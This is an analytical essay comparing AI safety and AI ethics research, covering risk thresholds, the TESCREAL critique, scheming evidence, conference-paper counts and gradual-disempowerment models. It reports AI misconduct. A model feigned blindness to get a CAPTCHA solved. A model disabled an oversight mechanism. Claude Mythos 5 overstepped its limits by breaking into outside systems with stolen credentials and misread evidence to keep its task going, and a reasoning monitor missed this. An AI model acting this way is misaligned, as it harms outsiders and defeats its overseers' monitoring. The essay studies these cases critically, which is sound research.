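The thresholds also affect which harms count. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That is far short of extinction, so longtermism can't fully explain why discrimination is missing. Counting incidents works well for explosions and hacked power grids but badly for harm that builds up through thousands of small decisions. A medical algorithm that sent too few patients for treatment could contribute to more than 50 deaths over several years without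 ever causing an incident of that size.

### The TESCREAL charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that AI safety descends from eugenics. They direct this charge at a group of ideologies they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic early form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence and want to bring it about safely, and cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. As Silva and Oduro summarize the argument, these movements rely on the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse. Their members are building advanced AI despite fearing apocalypse, and on this account the fear makes them want to build it first.

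The part about IQ doesn't fit Carlsmith's argument well. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He calls it highly multidimensional and says very little depends on the word. A critic could reject IQ and still worry about a system that outperforms every human strategist.

The charge fits Carlsmith's ethics better. His definition of existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and concerns humanity's long-term potential, a longtermist idea. Carlsmith also thinks that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right path for humanity, if people choose it. Transhumanists would probably find that more natural than most voters would. But the argument doesn't depend on either view, because it would be terrible if everyone now alive permanently lost control of their future, even for someone who gives no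 thought to the distant future.

The bundle is also so broad that it includes both people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want governments to ban it, so we can infer little about anyone's threat model from their membership. We can find out whether power-seeking AI is a real danger only by looking at how AI systems behave.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, writing from the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt much of the evidence on behavior. Their paper compares it in detail with ape-language research, perhaps because Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist.

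In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers raised apes and tried to teach them language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, but recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign demand for an orange. Perhaps the animals had just learned that signing a lot brings food.

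Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and found that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may have been scheming or following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it learned that another was better, and this would not be considered an existential risk.

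They also object to words such as "pretending", which one paper uses 137 times, because a model can play many characters and may have no self behind them. They think researchers who worry about AI, most of whom belong to one close community, will tend to see what they fear. Their conclusion is narrower than the chimpanzee comparison suggests, because they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also praise the field for sharing its code and data. Since their critique appeared in July 2025, AI models have misbehaved outside the laboratory.

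### Intrusions into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In each case, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target as part of a security exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed for an email account. This is a small example of seeking resources as a means to a goal, which the misalignment model predicts.

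Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Its investigators then looked for a comparison, roughly as Terrace had done. They restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the episode, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. It usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing its task, and had been reckless.

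The company now says it was wrong to rely on what Claude said it believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against taking such statements at face value, mainly because they expected researchers to exaggerate the danger. Here the same mistake made the behavior look safer than it was. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have made this mistake too and missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated.

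These results support some steps of the misalignment model much better than others. They show that a capable system can harm outsiders in ways its developer didn't intend, and that tests before release can miss the problem. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight, so the models weren't scheming. They were also carrying out an attack as instructed, without the cyber safeguards that protect ordinary products. In simulated versions of the exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5.

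Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorized actions in a separate test, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Misconfiguration therefore does not explain every incident. But the four incidents also had institutional causes. An outside contractor built the faulty exercises, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the break-ins. Studying only the model would explain little about why nobody noticed sooner.

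### Severity and neglect

Defenders of the current priorities usually argue that the risks they prioritize are more severe. When *Rolling Stone* asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about risks that Gebru had raised, he called replacement by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Carlsmith, like Shah and colleagues, also argues that people can't wait for such a failure and then learn from it.

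This is a good argument for taking misalignment seriously, and it holds even at the low end of Carlsmith's estimates. A 1 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control would be worth a great deal of effort to reduce. But severity has to be weighed against probability, and these probabilities are rough personal judgments, while discrimination has already harmed people.

A second defense is neglectedness, which effective altruists use to choose between causes. An extra researcher usually achieves more on a problem that few people work on, and AI safety is still a small field. On this view, someone can care about discrimination and still work on misalignment because others already study discrimination. The argument was strong when hardly any company or government took loss of control seriously. It is weaker now that the EU requires providers to assess that risk, and within the frameworks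 themselves, discrimination is more neglected than misalignment.

Severity can justify leaving everyday harms to other rules, but it doesn't explain why the frameworks cover some catastrophes and not others. If a small group used AI to seize permanent control of a government, the harm would last as long as that of many disasters the frameworks cover. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this risk by recommending internal controls that would bind even a company's chief executive once AI can automate research. But none of the twelve entries in METR's comparison names such a takeover, or the possibility that people might gradually give up control through decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

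## What conference papers treat as safety and what as ethics

Company frameworks mostly leave out discrimination, but the field of AI ethics studies it, along with other harms AI systems do to people and groups. The field has its own threat model, in which harm comes from how people build a system and where they use it, so it can happen even when the model works as designed. The harm falls on particular groups, often ones that institutions already treated badly. Researchers document it by auditing systems for unequal results, collecting cases from systems in use, and studying the people affected.

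In the invented tax office, the harm might start with old records. Suppose human examiners audited poor districts more than rich ones for decades. Most of the recorded cheating will be in poor districts, because nobody looked as hard elsewhere. Agents that learn from these records send more audits to the same districts, find more errors there and add them to the records. No agent has a hidden goal, and each audit may be justified on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares districts. Possible remedies include correcting the records, giving taxpayers a way to challenge their selection, and letting people from those districts help decide what the agents look for.

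AI ethics grew out of documented cases such as the biased health care algorithm, and newer models show bias too. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, though designed to curb explicit bias, still linked negative words disproportionately with Black people and favored men for leadership roles. A misalignment researcher might recognize this pattern, in which training improved the behavior that standard tests measure but left related behavior in place.

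AI safety and AI ethics still explain failures differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities on a larger scale. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and describes an engineer's complaint that the field's calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to implement.

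### A count of 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro asked whether researchers in either field treat racial harm as a safety problem. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class, rational man, as if he represented all of humanity. Europeans defined this figure, whom Wynter calls "Man", against Black and Indigenous peoples, and used the contrast to justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro argue that if AI safety researchers inherited this view, they will classify harms that would affect "Man" as catastrophes and harms to Black people as bias.

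To test this, they collected the main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It counted doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. A second model then reread those with longer instructions, dropped papers where ethics or safety was a side issue, and recorded each paper's methods, evidence and harms. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

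Silva and Oduro stated three expectations in advance, along with the results that would contradict them. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the conferences where safety papers appear, and it mostly did. The machine learning and language conferences published 97 percent of all safety papers. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55 percent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish only 2.5 percent of all papers, and 30 appeared at the four machine learning conferences. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent, and overtook the number of ethics papers that year.

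They also expected safety researchers to measure models and seldom study people. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of the safety papers. The safety and ethics fields used quite different evidence.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
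| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Finally, Silva and Oduro expected researchers to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure causes it. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers described the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that efforts to stop models producing toxic text harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. Silva and Oduro conclude that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

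### What the definition decides

The counting looks fairly sound. Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples with a model from a different family and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.91 on whether a paper names Black communities and 0.70 on whether it mentions harm to people. It was only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, so the totals for each field are less certain. One of the two authors, who wasn't neutral, then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. Nobody checked papers where both models might have made the same mistake.

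The bigger problem is what the researchers told the models to count as safety. They deliberately chose a narrow definition, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because company frameworks use it. One of their rules classifies papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they study it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, so it's not surprising that few of the papers counted as safety discuss racism.

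Silva and Oduro admit this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the labels, but only the one about where race-focused papers appear comes close. The number of safety papers that mention race depends on which papers count as safety. The vocabulary measure is better, but the model that coded the vocabulary had already received each paper's label. A paper on racial bias can also hardly avoid the word "bias", which Silva and Oduro list as typical of ethics.

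The comparison of 11 percent with 78 percent has a similar weakness. Their rules don't count a paper as mentioning harm to people if it mentions only catastrophic risk, so an abstract about preventing human extinction might be left out of the 11 percent. Their safety class also includes interpretability research on toy models, where there is little reason to discuss victims. Only 2 percent of interpretability papers mention harm to people, and excluding all interpretability papers would raise the safety figure to about 16 percent, still far below the figure for ethics.

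The models recorded named communities only for race-focused papers, so the data don't show how often safety papers name other groups, such as women or children. If the 246 safety papers that mention harm to people had named Black communities at the same rate as ethics papers that mention such harm, roughly six would have done so. The rule about social bias could easily account for six missing papers. Some safety researchers may also have tested for racial differences and reported the results only in the body of the paper, which the models did not read.

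Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wide definition of safety that includes work on bias. If Silva and Oduro had used it, their two classes would merge into 6,408 safety papers, of which 55 percent mention harm to people and 77, or 1.2 percent, name Black communities. The claim that no safety paper names these communities would then be false, even though the research would be the same. But 77 papers is very few however they are classified, and only five of them appeared at a machine learning conference.

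### Catastrophic risk is rare too

Silva and Oduro found even fewer papers on the dangers that AI safety is best known for. Only 28 safety papers, about one in every 2,500 papers they collected, were mainly about scheming and deception (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), controlling untrusted models (2) or biological risk (1). They found nine times as many papers focused on race.

This counts against the view that catastrophic risk dominates AI research. Roytburg and Miller call one version of that view the "distraction argument": worry about unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If that had happened at these conferences, ethics research should have lost ground. It grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total, though its share at the machine learning and language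 conferences had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. Ethics research might still have grown faster without competition from safety research.

However, 28 is too low to measure how much researchers care about catastrophe. Each paper got only one main topic, so the count would miss someone who studies interpretability in the hope of catching a scheming model. It also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Much of the work on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears in those places, partly because conferences are slow. Research papers are also a poor guide to political influence, and catastrophic risks feature much more prominently in company frameworks than in these proceedings. This should make the AI safety community uncomfortable, because companies test for dangers that few main-track papers examine directly.

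The low number also weakens the explanation that Silva and Oduro take from Wynter. If safety researchers were protecting "Man", they should be studying the catastrophes that would affect him. They mostly study what they can measure on a model with a computer, which would explain why they rarely write about race, people in general or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro could reply that Wynter also blames this ideal of rational man for discrediting other kinds of knowledge, so a preference for metrics fits the same pattern. Their counts can't settle this, but more than two thirds of ethics papers also use automated metrics, which suggests that the preference is common in computer science generally and not peculiar to the TESCREAL movements.

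Conference research on ethics has its own gaps. Fairness and privacy make up almost two thirds of it. Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about labor, including the work of people who label data, and 42 are mainly about the Global South or colonialism. More than half of the papers focused on race refer to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming a specific group.

### How far apart the two fields are

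Roytburg and Miller report what they call a schism between the people who write safety papers and those who write ethics papers. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences, then built a network linking researchers who had written together. They found that 83 percent of collaborations stay within one field. Moving from co-author to co-author, they could connect 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher in five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

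That word is too strong for their data. Just over half of the researchers in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their papers. The 83 percent figure seems to leave these people out or assign each to one side, because it matches the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) exactly if no collaboration involves any of them. Ethics researchers are also far from one another, as only 15 percent of ethics pairs connect within five steps, a smaller share than for pairs that cross between the fields.

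Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors are on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting almost everyone in the network, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

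Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly than Silva and Oduro do. They include robustness, meaning whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and all research on explaining models. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on papers that both studies covered, and found that they agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers but only 27 percent of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro had classified most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as safety. Under Roytburg and Miller's definition the two fields are about the same size, while Silva and Oduro count almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, so the choice of definition can change which field looks larger.

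Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Words such as "injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" appear almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost exclusively in the safety papers. Both fields study some of the same problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, but approach them differently. On governance, ethics researchers mostly want to know who is liable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers mostly want systems to stay reliable from development through use. When discussing models that anyone can download, safety researchers worry mainly about misuse, while some ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it.

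Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model read the papers in full and score how seriously each one engages with the other field. By this measure, 95.4 percent don't engage, even though 40 percent of safety papers and 25 percent of ethics papers mention the other field at least once. Only about 1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers reject the other field outright. The scores are somewhat subjective, because agreement in the human check was only moderate until the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments. The term "disengagement" also makes the situation sound worse than it is, since a paper on detecting tampered training data, for example, doesn't need a position on fairness.

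Safety and ethics research overlap most often on questions of values. Among the 59 papers that combine the two most closely, almost a third deal with moral reasoning, for instance by using a safety technique such as reward modeling to ask whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attacks. This is a missed opportunity, because the filters that harmed speakers of African American English show that protective measures can discriminate.

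### Broader searches

Other ways of counting make AI safety look much less focused on catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found them by searching two academic indexes for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and by following citations from 11 influential papers. The largest group of papers is about noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. The smallest is about undesirable behavior and includes the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older safety engineering of fields like aviation, and that equating it with existential risk is misleading.

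Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search terms explain part of this result. "Robust" brings in a lot of work on classifiers that cope with bad data, most of which Silva and Oduro would file under reliability. The search also closed in November 2023, before Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025. The breadth that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found is also mostly technical, so it doesn't show that the field pays much attention to who gets hurt. Their eight types of risk include hostile attacks, unsafe exploration and poor monitoring, but not discrimination.

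*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts bias as part of safety and includes papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, which conference counts can miss. It covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and only academics still worked on ethics and bias. Just 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice.

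They think commercial incentives explain much of the difference. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or invite regulation, while outsiders lack the usage data they would need to study the harm. University researchers barely did better, which fits the point about missing data but also means that working for a company can't be the whole reason.

### Why few researchers study people

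Studies of people are slow and expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* draws on a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another gave up a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Survey respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, followed by funding and access to participants. Worries about careers and publication scored much lower on average, though they mattered a lot to some individuals. One woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

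Lack of time, money or participants can't fully explain why technical researchers did far less research with people than social researchers, because the survey found no significant difference between disciplines in how much these problems held people back. Compared with social researchers, technical researchers were less sure how to do human studies, thought them less useful and more strongly preferred existing datasets. This is fairly direct evidence that training affects which evidence researchers look for, and therefore which harms they are likely to find. The real difference may be larger, since the survey relied on volunteers and probably missed the strongest skeptics of human studies.

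Safety researchers have a reasonable defense for making little use of human methods. Nobody can interview the victims of an AI takeover that hasn't happened, and respondents in general saw less advantage in these methods when a harm lay in the future. But people take part in many steps of the misalignment model, and researchers could study some of those steps now. For example, they could study whether managers notice when an agent hides evidence, or how quickly officials stop checking a system that is usually right.

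Conferences could ask for more studies of this kind, but a formal requirement might backfire. *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a paper look better grounded. Several interviewees already thought many human studies were too badly designed to answer their research questions.

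## Gradual disempowerment and the sociological objection to it

The misalignment model starts from an AI system with the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of their future without such a system, and without any AI plotting against them. In its scenario, AI improves bit by bit, and companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. Eventually, people can no longer influence the institutions they live under, and they may not survive.

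This is a structural account, but it comes from inside AI safety. One of its six authors is David Krueger, the Montreal professor who asked safety researchers why they avoid academic venues. The group also published a version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
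2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
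6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, which people exert deliberately, from implicit influence, which they have because they are needed. A boycott is explicit. Implicit influence is harder to notice. For example, an employer who needs skilled, healthy staff has a reason to want good schools and clinics, whatever the employer thinks of the people who use them. The paper lists consumer choice as explicit control, but treats ordinary shopping in aggregate, which steers production without anyone intending it to, as implicit.

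The third claim is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest real examples are states that live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. In the LessWrong discussion of *gradual disempowerment*, one reader wanted more concrete scenarios and more of the empirical claims behind them.

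### Seventy percent and sixty percent

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that today's economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Most consumers can afford coffee from the other side of the world because somebody needs their work and pays them for it.

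Suppose an economy produces $100. Workers receive $60 in wages and households spend $70. Leaving taxes and saving aside, households need another $10 from investments, pensions or benefits. If AI pushed wages down to $10, they would need $60 from those sources to keep spending $70. Whether they got it would depend on who owned the AI companies and what the government chose to pay out.

Growth could hide this change. If output rose tenfold to $1,000 and household spending doubled to $140, people would be twice as rich, but their spending would have fallen from 70 percent of the economy to 14 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. By then, most economic activity might serve AI operations, such as huge computing centers running calculations that no human understands. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for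 land, energy and raw materials.

Several pressures push employers in this direction. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster rival. Companies can copy an AI system but not an expert, and they don't have to pay a minimum wage to use it. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes their replacement more likely. Workers might get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that the paper bases on work by economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

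One reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies. In response, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

### How the systems weaken one another

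Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harmed or killed all its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

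Using one system to correct another may only shift the burden, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. Suppose a government responds to falling wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Citizens' basic needs are met, but they now depend on the state they used to fund, and the economy serves them only as long as the state does. If the state also regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever AI has done to their culture. Meanwhile, companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with cigarette profits for decades.

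If all three systems work fairly well today, these links could help keep them that way rather than only spreading trouble. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links favor nobody in particular, and that businesses, governments and audiences will all have reasons to replace people with AI. Their argument depends heavily on the second point. If AI were useful to businesses but useless to governments and artists, the state and the culture could plausibly keep the economy in check.

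*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, accepts the point about culture but finds the overall argument convincing mainly where AI systems are misaligned or a few people gain most of the power. Its reasoning is that otherwise people could tell their AI systems to look after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could occur even if every system follows its instructions. For example, a hiring system that always picks the cheapest competent candidate is doing its job, even if that candidate is always another AI. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues more simply that civilization serves people mostly because they are useful to its institutions, so we should expect it to serve them less when they aren't.

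### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In Kulveit and colleagues' model, people lose influence while institutions may run better than ever. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who coauthored two of the literature studies discussed earlier, instead describes institutions that gradually become fragile and then break. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

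Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed much of the trust people had in institutions and one another. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A healthier world might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

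Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that they were far less connected than the modern world, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse.

Her model treats the harms that ethics researchers study as possible steps toward an existential catastrophe. In a footnote, she suggests that intellectual background helps explain why the two fields had treated these harms and existential risk separately. Early work on existential risk was mostly about an agent acting on its environment, and its best-known authors often held rationalist, effective altruist or longtermist views. Some people working on ethical risks found those views irrelevant or objectionable.

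Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. If disinformation alone did 3 units of damage and unemployment alone did 5, the second claim would require the two together to do well over 8.

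Bales thinks the harms interact mainly by making society worse at dealing with problems. Rising inequality, for instance, can produce ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it with the support of an angry public. Governments exhaust themselves responding to cyberattacks. The rich are protected from much of the harm, so they have little reason to act, and disinformation makes it hard for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. This could end with a few people holding nearly all power, or with AI systems making the important decisions. It could also let a misaligned AI carry out a takeover that a healthier society would have stopped, so someone who accepts Bales's model has more reason to worry about misalignment.

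Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk into social conditions that make AI more dangerous, AI systems that change society, and "deleterious feedback loops" between the two. For example, a race between companies can lead one of them to release an untested model, and the release speeds up the race. Kilian's classification has no category for feedback loops that increase safety.

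### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual models leave out how people fight back. The paper concentrates on two models, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička welcomes their attention to politics and culture but calls both technologically deterministic. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker version accepts that society also influences technology but still treats technology as the stronger force.

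Both models borrow from systems theory, which studies how the parts of a whole affect one another through feedback. Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback dampens it, as a thermostat does. In the invented tax office, unfair audits might lead people to hide more income, which would lead the agents to audit more. The same audits might instead provoke protests and a law that brings back human examiners. Jedlička says the two models contain only feedback that reinforces risk. People in them are "relatively static onlookers", although people have often organized to resist disruptive technology.

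This is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, which prompts the government to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, mostly to explain why AI would weaken them. Both models therefore include opposition, but it never improves the outcome.

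Jedlička adds several mechanisms that could change the course of events. The first is interpretation, because people act on what they believe about a situation. If enough customers think their bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it, even if the real cause was bad management.

Beliefs have larger effects when organized groups act on them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Early signs include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters' 2023 demands for limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly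 skilled, so they may organize better than the textile workers did.

Early choices can also be hard to undo, which economists call path dependence. Britain settled a long dispute over railroad gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects that decisions about training data, or about whether to make a model available for anyone to download, could have equally lasting effects.

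Countries also differ in their institutions. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. AI will therefore spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent".

Finally, Jedlička turns to psychology. In an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and the robots gave them a sense of security while their mothers were away. People who grow up with AI companions may later defend AI politically. Others may experience the same systems as controlling and rebel against them, a response psychologists call reactance.

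Several of these mechanisms could speed up disempowerment. A powerful bloc of AI-loyalists would do so, and widespread attachment to AI companions might too. The mechanisms make more futures plausible, but they don't show that the bad ones are unlikely. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that the paper doesn't specify when each mechanism would be decisive.

### The social singularity

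Many writers on AI expect a technological singularity, a threshold beyond which AI progress transforms the world, and assume that social upheaval would come with it or after it. Jedlička argues that the upheaval could come first. A "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting the technological one. Suppose voters became convinced that superintelligence was two years away and elected a government that closed the largest data centers. The forecast would have changed the future of AI even if it was wrong, and if it was right, it would have helped prevent the predicted outcome.

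The reaction counts only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest and slow regulation don't qualify. It could stop AI progress, or it could fail and the technological singularity would follow. A government could also crush it, which might strengthen the existing order for decades.

Jedlička's idea is too vague to be a useful forecast. He doesn't say how much redirection is enough or when it might happen, so people could apply the term to almost any major political response afterwards. But he does recognize that warnings can affect the outcome, which the gradual models neglect. Kulveit and colleagues published their warning because they hope people will act on it. They say that intervention is still possible, and propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and mandatory human oversight, so they are less deterministic about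 the outcome than Jedlička suggests.

### Why resistance might fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so unions lose leverage once AI can do their members' work. Protest may become less effective too, if governments can use AI to predict unrest and shut it down early. And if the economy is booming, many people may not feel that anything is wrong.

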